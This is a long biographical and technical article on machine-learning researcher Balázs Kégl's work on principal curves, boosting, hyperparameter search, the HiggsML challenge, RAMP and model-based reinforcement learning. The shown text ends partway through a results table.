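# Balázs Kégl: His Career and Work in Machine Learning, from Hungary to CNRS and Huawei France

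## Hungary and Canada, to 2006: principal curves and boosting

Balázs Kégl is a Hungarian-born researcher in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn rules from data instead of being given them by a programmer. He has worked on curves that summarise sets of data points, boosting (combining many weak classifiers into an accurate one), the automatic tuning of learning algorithms, data challenges in the sciences, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from the results of its actions. Since 2015 he has also spoken publicly about the future of AI.

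Kégl received a master's degree in computer science from the Technical University of Budapest in 1994 and a doctorate from Concordia University in Montreal in 1999, according to the author note in *Learning and Design of Principal Curves*, a 2000 journal paper by Kégl, Krzyżak and colleagues. In January 2000 he began a postdoctoral fellowship at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, the address given for him in the paper. He then became an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal. A 2020 speaker biography from the Applied Machine Learning Days conference at EPFL, a Swiss university, doesn't say when he started in Montreal, but it lists his later posts: senior research scientist at CNRS, the French national research agency, from 2006 to 2019; head of the Center for Data Science at Paris-Saclay from 2014 to 2019; and then head of AI research at Huawei France. In 2011 he obtained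 his habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral students, from the Université Paris-Sud with *Contributions to machine learning*.

### Principal curves

Kégl's doctorate was in unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, each example comes with an answer, such as an image of a digit together with the digit. The program has to find a rule that predicts the digit from the image, and anyone can rank two rules by counting their mistakes on fresh examples. In unsupervised learning, the program gets only the images. In his thesis, *Principal Curves*, Kégl (1999) described the task as predicting each data point from a compressed version of itself, with two conflicting aims: to lose little information and to use few parameters. A test set can't determine the right balance between them. For example, a long curve through a cloud of points may follow them more closely than a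 short one, but which is better depends on what the curve is for. Kégl concluded that nobody can design a "turnkey" algorithm for such problems, and that a designer should aim for a few adjustable parameters with clear effects.

The simplest summary of this kind is the first principal component line, the straight line with the smallest average squared distance to the data, measured at right angles to the line. It fits poorly when the data bend. In his Stanford dissertation, *Principal Curves and Surfaces*, Trevor Hastie (1984) replaced the line with a smooth curve through the "middle" of the data, and he and Werner Stuetzle published the idea in a journal in 1989. They defined the middle by self-consistency, which means that each point on the curve is the average of all the data that have it as their nearest point on the curve. In symbols, f(t) = E[X | t_f(X) = t], where t_f(X) is the position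 on the curve nearest to the random data point X. To find such a curve, Hastie started from the principal component line, projected the data onto it, replaced each of its points with a local average of the data projecting nearby, and repeated the two steps with the new curve.

The definition is attractive but hard to work with. Hastie proved that self-consistent curves are critical points of the expected squared distance, meaning that a slight, smooth change to such a curve does not change the distance to first order. But a critical point need not be a minimum. By 2000 mathematicians had proved that self-consistent curves exist in only a few special cases, such as radially symmetric densities and the uniform density on a rectangle or a ring, and nobody knew whether they exist for all reasonable densities. Nor had anyone proved that the iteration converges, since the averaging step can produce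 a curve with corners, which the definition excludes. Because the curve may not exist, it also makes little sense to ask how fast an estimate approaches it as the data accumulate.

Adam Krzyżak, Kégl's supervisor at Concordia, suggested the problem to him, and Tamás Linder guided the first stages. Kégl, Krzyżak and Linder worked with Kenneth Zeger of the University of California, San Diego, to define principal curves. The principal component line has the smallest expected squared distance to the data of all straight lines, and they required the same of curves. For a curve f, let Δ(f) = E[min_t ‖X − f(t)‖²] be the squared distance from a random data point X to the closest point of the curve, averaged over the distribution of X. They defined a principal curve of length L as a curve that minimises Δ(f) among all curves no longer than L.

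A data set of three points, (0,0), (1,1) and (2,0), shows why the length limit is needed. The best straight line is y = 1/3. It misses the two outer points by 1/3 and the middle one by 2/3, so the mean squared distance is (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9)/3 = 2/9. A curve of two segments through all three points has distance 0 and length 2√2, or about 2.83. Any finite data set has a curve through all its points, so without a limit the distance can always be reduced to 0 by a curve that doesn't summarise the data. A limit of L = 2, the length of the line y = 1/3 between x = 0 and x = 2, is too short for a curve through all three points but still allows a bend. For example, the two-segment curve with corners at (0.2, 0.13), (1, 0.73) and (1.8, 0.13) also has length 2, and its mean squared distance is about 0.06, less than a third of the line's.

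Hastie and Stuetzle had required their curves to be smooth and never to cross themselves. Kégl and his co-authors dropped both conditions, because either can prevent any curve from achieving the minimum distance to the data. If the data lie along a line with a corner, for example, smooth curves can come arbitrarily close to zero distance but never reach it. Dropping the conditions allowed them to prove that a principal curve of length L exists for every distribution with finite variance.

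The proof is a short compactness argument. Each curve of length at most L can be traced at constant speed in one unit of time, so its speed never exceeds L. Curves that share this speed limit and stay inside a bounded region form a compact family, by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem. Any sequence of these curves whose distances approach the lowest possible value therefore has a subsequence that converges to a curve attaining that value. The argument does not show that this curve is unique, and several may attain the same value.

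With existence settled, the four could ask how accurately a principal curve can be estimated from data. Suppose n data points come independently from a distribution on a bounded convex region of diameter D. Among all polygonal lines (chains of straight segments) with k segments and length at most L, take the one with the smallest average squared distance to those points. On fresh data, its average squared distance exceeds that of the true principal curve for two reasons. A chain of k segments cannot follow a curve exactly, which adds error of order DL/k, and a chain with many segments also fits random variation in the sample, which adds error of order √(k/n). Making k proportional to the cube root of n balances the two, and the excess then shrinks at the rate n^(−1/3), so eight times as much data halves the bound. The exponent does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the constant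 factor does. In the thesis Kégl presented this as the first known proof that a method of estimating principal curves is consistent, meaning that the estimate's error tends to the best achievable one as the data grow.

The theorem is less useful for working with an actual data set. It holds for any length L but gives little guidance on choosing one, and searching all k-segment chains for the best one takes too much computation to be practical. In 2000, nobody knew what a principal curve of a given length looks like, even for a Gaussian distribution.

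### The polygonal line algorithm

*A Polygonal Line Algorithm for Constructing Principal Curves*, which Kégl, Krzyżak and colleagues presented at the NIPS machine learning conference in 1998, had already described a procedure that needed less computation. The 2000 journal paper slightly revised it.

1. Start with a single segment, the shortest stretch of the principal component line that contains the projections of all the data points.
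2. Assign every data point to the nearest vertex or segment of the current chain.
3. Move each vertex in turn, holding the others still, so as to reduce the sum of two terms: the squared distances of the points belonging to that vertex and its adjoining segments, and a penalty on sharp corners.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vertices settle.
5. Add a new vertex at the midpoint of the segment with the most data points (the longest such segment, if there is a tie), and return to step 2.
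6. Stop once the number of segments exceeds 0.3 · n^(1/3) · r/√Δₙ, where r is the radius of the data and Δₙ the current average squared distance.

For a vertex where two segments meet at angle γ, the corner penalty is r²(1 + cos γ). It is zero when the chain is straight and rises to 2r² when the chain doubles back. The four had considered penalizing length instead, which would have been closer to the definition, but the results depended heavily on the penalty's weight and the curves came out too flat at the bends, a bias the Hastie–Stuetzle algorithm shares. The weight on the corner penalty rises with the number of segments and with the noise, so the chain can move freely early on and becomes stiffer as it grows. On 100 noisy points around a half circle, the procedure ended with 15 segments.

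The theorem covers the best possible chain under a hard limit on length, whereas the algorithm sets no such limit and improves the chain locally, one vertex at a time. The algorithm still uses the theorem's cube-root rule for the number of segments and its criterion, squared distance to the curve. Self-organising maps, a related family of methods, measure distance only to the vertices, so they need more vertices to trace the same shape. Kégl and his co-authors had no proof that their algorithm converges, but it did in all their tests.

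Each pass through step 2 takes on the order of nk operations, and growing the chain one segment at a time brings the total to nk². Since the stopping rule keeps k near the cube root of n, the whole run takes on the order of n^(5/3) operations, compared with n² for the Hastie–Stuetzle algorithm. For 10,000 points, that is about 20 times fewer, ignoring constants. Kégl and his coauthors called the gain slight, and noted that splitting every segment at once or fixing k in advance would reduce the computation much more, with some loss of robustness.

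For the comparisons, they mostly scattered points around a known plane curve with Gaussian noise. On the usual test cases, 100 points around a circle or a half circle, the new algorithm did about as well as Hastie and Stuetzle's, which showed somewhat more bias on the circle. On a stretched and skewed half circle, the Hastie–Stuetzle curve failed to follow the shape, while the new algorithm's polygonal line stayed fairly close. With very little noise, or with 10,000 points, the polygonal line nearly coincided with the underlying curve.

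They judged most of this by eye. As Kégl and colleagues explained in 1998, the curve that generates noisy data is in general not a principal curve under either definition, so there is no correct curve to measure the results against. The one numerical study, on circles with 10 to 10,000 points and seven levels of noise, covers only their own algorithm. The claim that it performs better therefore rests on about a dozen plotted examples, which are only suggestive.

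They also reported two kinds of failure. On zigzags with many right-angled turns, both algorithms smoothed the corners away, and the polygonal line algorithm recovered them only with the penalty constant reduced from 0.13 to 0.02. On spirals with enough turns, both got stuck between the initial straight line and the correct curve. Starting from a chain of eight hand-placed vertices fixed this for the polygonal line algorithm but not for the other. Both fixes required someone who knew what the curve should look like, which is consistent with Kégl's remark about turnkey methods.

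Kégl applied the algorithm to handwriting, where a good starting point mattered. The aim was to reduce the black pixels of a written character to a thin, smooth skeleton from which one could recover the path of the pen. Kégl and his co-authors treated the centre of each black pixel as a data point and ran the algorithm on digits from a collection held by NIST, the US standards institute. It worked on simple digits. For digits with loops or crossings, they added vertices where more than two segments can meet, and replaced the straight initial line with a rough skeleton from an existing thinning method. The thesis extends this work to continuous handwriting and its compression, and Kégl and Krzyżak published a full account in a journal in 2002.

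### Boosting

In Montreal, Kégl turned mainly to supervised learning, especially boosting. *A Short Introduction to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) traces boosting to Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant's question of whether a learning method that does only slightly better than guessing can be made as accurate as desired. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1995, is a practical way to do this.

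The algorithm keeps a weight on every training example, equal at the start. In each round, a simple learner produces a weak classifier, and the algorithm computes its error ε, the total weight of the examples it gets wrong. The classifier's vote has weight α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is large when ε is small. The algorithm then multiplies the weights of the misclassified examples by e^α and those of the others by e^(−α), and rescales them to sum to 1. The final classifier combines the weighted votes of the weak classifiers from all rounds.

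Suppose there are ten examples, each with weight 0.1, and the first weak classifier gets three of them wrong. Then ε = 0.3 and α is about 0.42. After the update, each of the three hard examples weighs 0.167 and each of the seven easy ones 0.071, so each group has a total weight of one half. The first classifier is no better than chance on the new weights, so the next one has to be different. If the weighted error is 0.3 or less in every round, the combined vote gets fewer than 1.3 per cent of the training examples wrong after 50 rounds. Accuracy on new data often keeps improving after the training error has reached zero, for reasons that researchers were still debating when Freund and Schapire wrote. They also warned that boosting seems especially sensitive to noise in the data.

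Kégl worked on the theory of boosting as well as its applications. The online bibliography *Balázs Kégl* lists two papers, from 2003 and 2004, on median boosting, which extends boosting from classification to predicting numbers. It also lists another 2004 paper on regularising the weak classifiers, which means limiting their complexity.

The best-known application from these years was to music. In 2005 Casagrande, Eck and Kégl, in *Frame-Level Speech/Music Discrimination using AdaBoost*, took a boosting method for images and adapted it to tell speech from music. In 2006 James Bergstra, Norman Casagrande, Dumitru Erhan, Douglas Eck and Kégl, all at Montreal, predicted the genre and artist of a song from its sound alone in *Aggregate features and ADABOOST for music classification*. They cut each recording into frames of about 46 milliseconds and computed several kinds of acoustic measurement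 for every frame. They grouped the frames into segments of several seconds and kept only the mean and variance of each measurement over a segment. They classified the segments with AdaBoost and combined the results to label the song.

Their weak classifiers were small decision trees or decision stumps, which compare a single measurement with a threshold. Because each stump uses only one measurement, boosting stumps also selects the useful measurements from a long list. Training time grows in proportion to the number of examples, while for support vector machines, the main competitor, it grows with the square of that number.

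At MIREX 2005, an international contest in music information retrieval, the tree version came first of 13 entries in genre recognition, with 82.3 per cent, and the stump version came second, with 81.8 per cent. The best entry from another team reached 78.8 per cent. In artist recognition the same two programs came second and third of seven, with 68.6 and 66.7 per cent, behind Michael Mandel and Daniel Ellis with 72.5 per cent. Kégl co-wrote the journal paper but is not named on the contest submissions, which list Bergstra, Casagrande and Eck. Bergstra and colleagues noted that the organisers ran each program only once on each of two collections, each with around 500 test songs, so the smaller gaps are hard to interpret.

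The contest allowed 24 hours for training, and the team had used segments of 13.9 seconds to be sure of finishing. In later experiments without the time limit, segments of around 3.5 seconds worked best for most of the classifiers they tried. Shorter segments provide more training examples, but the averages over each segment become noisier.

Kégl continued this line of work after moving to France, mostly with Róbert Busa-Fekete. In *Boosting products of base classifiers*, Kégl and Busa-Fekete (2009) made each weak classifier by multiplying the outputs of a few stumps. With three stumps per product, they reached an error of 1.26 per cent on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Among methods that did not use the fact that the data were images, only deep belief nets, an early form of deep learning, had done better, at 1.00 per cent. In *Fast boosting using adversarial bandits*, Busa-Fekete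 and Kégl (2010) reduced the computation needed for training by about a factor of ten at similar accuracy. They used a bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which of several options works best, to choose which subset of features to search in each round.

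## CNRS and Paris-Saclay, 2006 to 2019: hyperparameter search and data challenges

In 2006 Kégl left the Université de Montréal, where he had taught since 2001, for a CNRS post at the Linear Accelerator Laboratory (LAL), a particle physics laboratory with about 330 staff in Orsay, near Paris. The biography in *Balázs Kégl will run a Seminar@SystemX on 19th December*, a talk notice from the French research institute IRT SystemX, gives these dates but no reason for the move. According to the HiggsML challenge website, physicists had used machine learning since the 1990s, including neural networks and boosted decision trees, a form of the boosting Kégl had studied in Montreal. Formal ties between machine learning and physics were still rare. One exception was AppStat, LAL's machine learning and statistics team, which dates from 2006 and which Kégl led.

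Part of AppStat's work concerned simulators. Physicists can often simulate what a detector would record for a given particle, but they need to infer the particle from the record, and each simulation takes computing time. In 2010 Kégl launched SimInOLe, a four-year project with a budget of about €1 million, to make such inferences with fewer simulations. *Siminole kick-off meeting* (Kégl, 2010) describes the project's three problems: finding the input with the best output, inferring the causes of an observation, and training a model to predict those causes directly. The physicists came from Pierre Auger, a cosmic-ray observatory, and JEM-EUSO, a project for a cosmic-ray telescope in space. The Siminole website lists Róbert Busa-Fekete, Rémi Bardenet, Djalel Benbouzid, François-David Collin and Matthias Brendel as AppStat members alongside Kégl.

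Another project aimed to make classification faster. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, produces hundreds of millions of proton collisions per second, of which an experiment keeps only about 400. The system that selects them, called the trigger, has to classify collisions in real time. A boosted classifier normally runs all its weak classifiers on every example. Benbouzid, Busa-Fekete and Kégl designed one that goes through them in order and, at each step, evaluates the next one, skips it, or stops and classifies the example from the votes so far. It learns a policy that balances accuracy against time, so an obvious background event may need only one evaluation, while a doubtful event may need many. Kégl and Benbouzid worked with Vava Gligorov of CERN and Mike Williams of MIT to apply the idea to LHCb, one of the collider's experiments. Kégl (2014)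 described the method in *Machine Learning in High-Energy Physics*, a talk at CERN, and presented such methods as something trigger designers had yet to exploit.

### Hyperparameter search

Training a neural network, like running a simulator, takes a lot of computation, so it helps to choose the hyperparameters for each run carefully. These are the settings that a researcher fixes before training, such as the number of layers. In 2011 most researchers tuned them by hand or tried every combination on a grid. In *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011), James Bergstra, Bardenet, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and Kégl proposed two ways to automate the search. Bergstra had earlier worked with Kégl on music classification.

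They argued that tuning is part of the learning algorithm and that researchers should report it as such. Some recent advances in image classification had come from tuning simple methods more thoroughly, without new ideas about learning. One therefore cannot say how well a type of network performs on a task without specifying how the researcher searched for its settings.

Both of their methods use the results so far to build a cheap statistical model of how the error y depends on the settings x, and then train a network with the settings that look most promising. The measure of promise is expected improvement. Given a target error y*, it is the average amount by which a new trial would beat the target, with any result worse than the target counting as zero:

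EI(x) = ∫ max(y* − y, 0) p(y|x) dy.

Suppose the target is an error of 20 per cent. One group of settings will certainly give 19 per cent, so its expected improvement is 1 point. Another is equally likely to give 15 or 30 per cent. Its average error is worse, at 22.5 per cent, but its expected improvement is half of 5 points, or 2.5. The criterion selects the second group because a bad trial wastes only the time it takes to run.

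The first method models p(y|x), the probability of each error given the settings, with Gaussian processes, a standard tool for estimating an unknown function and the uncertainty at each point. The second, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), models p(x|y), the probability of the settings given the error.

1. Train networks with 30 random settings.
2. Rank all trials so far by error, and set y* so that the best 15 per cent fall below it.
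3. Estimate two probability densities over the settings, ℓ(x) from the good trials and g(x) from the rest.
4. Draw 100 candidates from ℓ and choose the one with the highest ratio ℓ(x)/g(x).
5. Train a network with those settings, add the result to the list and return to step 2.

The ratio follows from expected improvement. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) = p(x|y)p(y)/p(x). For every error below y*, p(x|y) is ℓ(x), which does not depend on y and can move outside the integral. What remains inside is the same for all settings, so only ℓ(x)/p(x) matters. Writing γ for the share of good trials, p(x) = γℓ(x) + (1 − γ)g(x), and therefore

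EI(x) ∝ 1 / (γ + (1 − γ) g(x)/ℓ(x)).

This rises whenever ℓ(x)/g(x) rises, so the algorithm never has to calculate the expected improvement itself.

For a numerical setting, each density combines the initial distribution with a bell curve around every value tried. For a choice among options, the algorithm adds the number of times each option occurred to its initial weight. Suppose a network can have one, two or three layers, each with an initial weight of 1. Of 20 trials, 3 gave good results, one with two layers and two with three. The weights for the good results become 1, 2 and 3, so ℓ is 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If the other 17 trials split 7, 6 and 4, then g is 8/20, 7/20 and 5/20. The ratios ℓ/g are about 0.42, 0.95 and 2, and three layers have nearly four times the expected improvement of one.

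"Tree-structured" refers to settings that exist only if others take certain values. For instance, a network with one layer has no third-layer size, so TPE updates the density for that size only from networks that have a third layer. Within a branch, each setting has its own density, so TPE can miss a pair of settings that work well only in combination.

Bergstra and colleagues tested the methods on deep belief networks with 32 hyperparameters. They first tried random search on six image problems. On several, the best of 32 random trials matched the results of an earlier study in which experts had searched by hand with the help of grids. They then compared all the methods on the two problems where random search had done least reliably. In "convex", the network must tell whether a shape is convex, and in "MRBI" it must recognise rotated digits over background images. The automatic methods had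 up to 200 trials each, while the experts had used 82 on convex and 27 on MRBI. The margins of error are 0.30 to 0.34 percentage points on convex and 0.44 on MRBI.

| Search method | Error on convex (%) | Error on MRBI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TPE | 14.13 | 44.55 |
| Gaussian process | 16.70 | 47.08 |
| Manual | 18.63 | 47.39 |
| Random | 18.97 | 50.52 |

TPE found the best network on both problems, and each search took about 24 hours on five graphics processors. After 200 trials, TPE took around 10 seconds to propose new settings, compared with 150 for the Gaussian process. The methods were not tested on quite equal terms, because TPE was the only automatic one that could move outside the initial range of each setting. The manual search had covered a narrower space, in which all layers had the same size. Each sequential method also ran only once per problem, so the error margins don't show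 how much a second search might have differed. Bergstra and colleagues offered several explanations for TPE's lead over the Gaussian process but tested none of them. The results are good evidence that automatic search can beat experts, but weaker evidence that TPE is better than the Gaussian process.

TPE spread largely through software. Bergstra released it in a free package called Hyperopt. The Japanese company Preferred Networks later made it the default search method in its own package, Optuna. Users of either package can apply TPE to any program that takes settings and returns a score.

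### The Higgs boson challenge

Kégl's next large project was a public contest based on a problem from his own laboratory. In 2012 two experiments at CERN, ATLAS and CMS, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson after detecting its decays into pairs of other bosons. Physicists then wanted to see it decay into particles of a different class, such as tau leptons, which are heavy relatives of the electron. ATLAS reported the first evidence of this in 2013, but the signal was too weak to count as a discovery.

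The HiggsML challenge ran from May to September 2014 on Kaggle, a website for data contests. Its organisers were three ATLAS physicists, David Rousseau and Claire Adam-Bourdarios of LAL and Glen Cowan of Royal Holloway in London, and three machine learning researchers, Kégl, Cécile Germain and Isabelle Guyon. It drew 1,785 teams, more than any earlier Kaggle contest. Their 1,942 members made 35,772 submissions.

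Participants received 250,000 simulated collisions, each with 30 measurements and a label, "signal" for a Higgs boson decaying into taus or "background" for anything else. They had to label another 550,000. Scores on 100,000 of these appeared on a public leaderboard during the contest, and scores on the remaining 450,000 determined the winners. In the 2012 data, physicists expected about 1,000 signals and 500,000 background events to pass a first selection. The simulator can produce any number of signals, so each simulated event carried a weight that restored the real proportions.

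Ordinary accuracy would be a poor score here, since a program that labels everything as background is right 99.8 per cent of the time. Physicists instead select a region where signals should be common, count the real events in it, and ask whether there are more than background alone would produce. Let s and b be the weighted counts of signal and background events that a participant selects. The score was the approximate median significance:

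AMS = √(2((s + b + 10) ln(1 + s/(b + 10)) − s)).

It estimates how many standard deviations, or sigmas, the count would lie above the expected background. When b is much larger than s, the estimate is close to s/√b. The usual threshold for a discovery is 5 sigma, which background alone would reach about 3 times in 10 million.

With s = 50 and b = 90, b + 10 is 100. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.4055, and multiplying it by 150 gives 60.82. Subtracting 50 leaves 10.82, and the square root of twice that is about 4.65, just below the threshold for a discovery.

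The 10 has no physical meaning. In Kégl, Rousseau and colleagues' *Introduction to the HEPML Workshop and the HiggsML Challenge* (2014), the organisers explained that the best scores in trial runs had sometimes come from tiny regions, where scores depend heavily on luck. A region with s = 10 and b = 1 would score 5.72 without the 10 and 2.68 with it. For the larger region above, the 10 lowers the score only from 4.87 to 4.65.

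Standard learning algorithms cannot maximise this score directly. They adjust a model in small steps to reduce a sum of errors over the examples, but the AMS is not a sum over events, and it jumps whenever an event enters or leaves the region. Most participants trained a model to rank events by how signal-like they were, then looked for the cut-off with the highest AMS.

Adam-Bourdarios, Cowan and colleagues analysed the results in *How Machine Learning won the Higgs Boson Challenge* (2016). The top ten scored between 3.76 and 3.80. A benchmark built with TMVA, a package widely used by particle physicists, scored about 3.50 and came 782nd. Gábor Melis won with a combination of 70 neural networks. Most other leading entries combined decision trees, often with XGBoost, a boosting package by Tianqi Chen and Tong He. XGBoost without tuning scored about 3.64 after minutes of computation, while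 Melis's approach required months of tuning. Chen and He won a separate prize for the model most useful to physicists. In *Scientific Data Challenges* (2019), Rousseau considered XGBoost the more lasting contribution.

The top scores differed little. For a fixed model and cut-off, Kégl and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of the final score at about 0.04, as large as the whole range of the top ten. All the entries were scored on the same events, so the differences between them are somewhat less uncertain than the individual scores, and Melis's model stayed ahead of the others at every cut-off. The winner's lead over the benchmark is much clearer. Rousseau put it at 20 per cent, equivalent to collecting 40 per cent more data. However, the winning score is less than 9 per cent above the benchmark's 3.50, equivalent to about 18 per cent more data. Rousseau's figure presumably refers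 to a simpler version of TMVA.

A higher AMS also doesn't necessarily mean a stronger discovery, because the organisers had left out systematic errors, the uncertainty about the simulation itself. Kégl gave an example with 250 signal and 5,000 background events, nominally a 3.5 sigma result. If the background estimate could be off by 500 events, the possible error would be twice the signal. ATLAS had excluded the region where this happens from its own analysis.

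### The Center for Data Science and RAMP

Kégl became less enthusiastic about data challenges as the contest ended. In his CERN talk of September 2014, he had recommended them as a way to get "meaningful solutions to difficult technical problems". At the December workshop, he said that they optimise only "a tiny segment of the complete workflow". The problem has to stay close to one that existing software can handle, or few people will take part. Participants compete when they could learn more by collaborating. They also submit predictions, so the organisers don't automatically receive the programs that produced them. The Higgs challenge had taken 18 months to organise and four to run, and on his slide he put "??" for the number of months needed to bring the lessons into physics.

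By then Kégl could try something else at the Paris-Saclay Center for Data Science (CDS). In *Balázs Kégl*, an interview published by the Université Paris-Saclay in February 2015, he described the CDS as a loose group of about 250 scientists in 35 laboratories. Roughly half worked on methods such as statistics and machine learning, and the other half had data to analyse, in fields from physics to the social sciences. The CDS helped them find each other and gave joint projects initial funding. Kégl thought that most obstacles in data science were social and organisational, such as finding the right expert for a problem and getting people with different skills to work together.

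The CDS was already holding one-day coding sessions, and these grew into Rapid Analytics and Model Prototyping (RAMP). Kégl presented RAMP in *Data Challenges and RAMPs* with Alexandre Gramfort of Télécom ParisTech, Akın Kazakçı of the École des Mines, Isabelle Guyon, Camille Marini and Mehdi Cherti. The first event in that presentation, on classifying variable stars, took place on 10 April 2015, although the IRT SystemX biography dates RAMP to 2016.

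In a RAMP, participants submit code. The organisers first divide the problem into a workflow of separate parts and write most of it, including data loading and scoring. Participants supply the rest, often just two short files: a feature extractor, which turns raw data into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which makes a prediction from those numbers. A server trains and tests every submission in the same way. It also blends the models by combining their predictions into one.

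The Paris-Saclay Center for Data Science's *Data challenges with modularization and code submission* gives three reasons for this design. The organisers end up with a working program, participants can read and reuse each other's code, and organisers can pose problems that they could not pose in an ordinary challenge. In forecasting, for instance, anyone who holds the test data can look up the later values the model is supposed to predict. Participants in several RAMPs had to forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, six months ahead.

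A RAMP on 11 May 2016 dealt with safety checks on chemotherapy drugs before patients receive them. A laser spectrometer records a spectrum from the drug in its bag, and the model has to identify the drug and estimate its concentration. The workflow used a feature extractor and a classifier to identify the drug, then a second extractor and a regression model to estimate the concentration. Over the event, the error in identifying the drug fell from 9 to 3 per cent and the error in concentration from 20 to 12 per cent. Gains in other RAMPs ranged from slight, in an economics problem, to a rise in accuracy from 30 to 70 per cent in classifying insects. RAMP organisers deliberately gave participants a working but unoptimised model to start from, so part of each gain reflects a low starting point.

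One-day events had 20 to 50 participants, who could see all the code from the start. Student courses lasted one to three weeks. Participants first worked without seeing each other's code, in a closed phase, and then could read and copy it in an open phase. This order matters because people who copy early tend to build similar models, and blending models helps most when they make different mistakes. One contest on pollinating insects offered prizes of €4,500 for the closed phase and €3,000 for the open phase.

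In his 2017 talk *RAMP Data Challenges with Modularization and Code Submission*, Kégl reported what he had learned from more than 5,000 models. The open phase helped novices catch up and sometimes also improved the best model and the blend. People who combined ideas from several submissions often beat the automatic blend. On some data, hand-designed features easily beat deep learning. This agrees with the Higgs challenge, where Melis's winning score dropped by 13 per cent without the quantities physicists had derived by hand.

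His most surprising finding was that student courses clearly did better than one-day events full of researchers. Kégl listed possible reasons, including more participants, more time, stronger incentives and the closed phase. The two formats differed in all these ways, so the comparison can't show which ones mattered. Courses became a large part of RAMP's use. In one on detecting solar storms, master's students submitted 700 models in three weeks, a process he called "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network.

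Code submission also has drawbacks. The organisers have to pay for and manage the computers that run everyone's programs, and Kégl admitted in a later version of *RAMP Data Challenges with Modularization and Code Submission* that setting up RAMP had been "long and hard". Requiring code can also deter participants. Rousseau later helped organise TrackML, a contest on reconstructing particle paths, without Kégl. About 630 people took part in its first phase, in which they uploaded results. For the second, which required code and ran on a different website, about 100 registered and only 10 submitted anything substantial. Rousseau attributed the drop to several things, among them the site's lower profile, the need to write fast code in C++ and the work of packaging a program for submission. Of these, RAMP's ready-made starting code reduces only the packaging work.

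Kégl was already at Huawei when he looked back on RAMP in *Machine Learning for Scientific Workflows*, a talk from around October 2019. He and his colleagues had built and optimised about 20 workflows in three years. His main conclusion was that data scientists had excellent tools for solving a problem but little know-how for managing the work around it. He advised them to set up the whole workflow with a simple model before improving the model.

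The platform remained available as free software after his time at the CDS. *The Rapid Analytics and Model Prototyping (RAMP) framework* (2019), a conference abstract by two of its developers, describes a set of packages that let anyone run a challenge on their own server. RAMP's developer documentation still listed them for installation in 2025. Rousseau's later contests on the Higgs boson, in 2024 and 2025, ran on a different platform, Codabench.

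## Huawei France, from 2019: learning to control systems from little data

In 2019 Kégl became head of AI research at Huawei France, part of the Chinese telecommunications company. According to AMLD, he was on leave from CNRS. His papers since then list his address as Noah's Ark Lab, a Huawei AI laboratory in Paris. In June 2026 his profile at ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers, still listed both CNRS and Huawei Research. It gave no job title, so it is unclear whether he still heads AI research.

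His main subject at Huawei was reinforcement learning for physical systems. Programs had reached a superhuman level at Go and video games by practising in simulators, which can run faster than real time and as often as needed. But a factory or a telecommunications network runs in real time, and its engineers will not let a program try random settings. Roboticists call learning under such conditions micro-data reinforcement learning, because data are scarcer than computing power. Better control could be worth a lot of money. In *Model-based micro-data reinforcement learning*, Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas (2021) estimated that one per cent of US manufacturing's yearly energy bill is roughly a billion dollars.

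They worked on model-based reinforcement learning, in which the program first learns to predict how the system will respond to an action and then uses these predictions to choose what to do. This usually takes far less data than learning to act directly. Engineers can also experiment with the learned model before relying on it to control the real system. But nobody had carefully compared the available types of model. Most researchers tested a model together with a particular planning method, so it was hard to tell which of the two was responsible for good results.

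### The micro-data study

Kégl, Gabriel Hurtado and Albert Thomas kept the planner fixed and changed only the model. Their test system was Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links that hangs from a pivot. At each step the program can push the lower link one way or the other, or do nothing, and it earns a reward between 0 and 4 for how high the arm reaches. Each experiment was a loop:

1. Act at random for 200 steps and record what happens.
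2. Train the model on everything recorded so far.
3. Control the arm for another 200 steps. Before each step, simulate 100 random sequences of ten actions in the model, find the sequence with the highest predicted reward, and carry out its first action.
4. Add the new record to the data and return to step 2.

They scored each model on reward and speed. The reward score was the average reward per step in the second half of the run, R, as a share of what the same planner earns using the arm's true equations instead of a model, with both measured above the 0.12 per step that random actions earn. The planner with the true equations earns 2.104 per step, so the score is (R − 0.12)/(2.104 − 0.12). Speed was the number of steps on the real system before this score reached 70 per cent.

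The models differed mainly in how they express uncertainty. The simplest ones predict a single value for each variable, with the same margin of error everywhere. A more flexible network predicts a bell curve whose width depends on the situation. A mixture density net predicts several bell curves at once:

p(y|s) = Σ wᵢ(s) N(y; μᵢ(s), σᵢ²(s)),

where s describes the current state, y is the next observation, and the network outputs the weight, centre and width of every curve. In the autoregressive version, the model predicts the variables one after another and uses each in predicting the next, so that the predictions stay consistent with each other.

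Using several bell curves matters when the next value could fall in either of two separate ranges. Acrobot's angles run from −π to π, with 0 hanging down, so an upright link can have an angle near either limit. Suppose the next angle is equally likely to be 3.1 or −3.1. These positions are only about 0.08 radians apart, but their average is 0, or straight down. A single bell curve fitted to both is centred at 0, and a planner that relies on it will plan for an arm in the wrong place. A mixture can put one narrow curve near each limit. To see how much this mattered, Kégl and his co-authors also ran the experiment with the sines and cosines of the angles as the prediction targets, which removes the jump between π and −π.

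| Model | Raw angles: reward (%) | Raw angles: steps to 70% | Sines and cosines: reward (%) | Sines and cosines: steps to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of ten curves | 96.8 | 2,200 | 98.0 | 1,670 |
| Autoregressive mixture of ten | 96.3 | 1,680 | 97.7 | 1,340 |
| The same, planning with its mean only | 70.9 | 3,960 | 98.6 | 1,300 |
| Autoregressive single curve | 73.0 | 3,320 | 98.2 | 1,400 |
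| PETS | 71.5 | 7,260 | 99.2 | 1,040 |
| PETS, planning with its mean only | – | – | 99.5 | 840 |
| Ordinary neural network, mean only | 70.3 | 5,660 | 96.3 | 1,440 |
| Linear regression | 21.5 | never | −1.1 | never |

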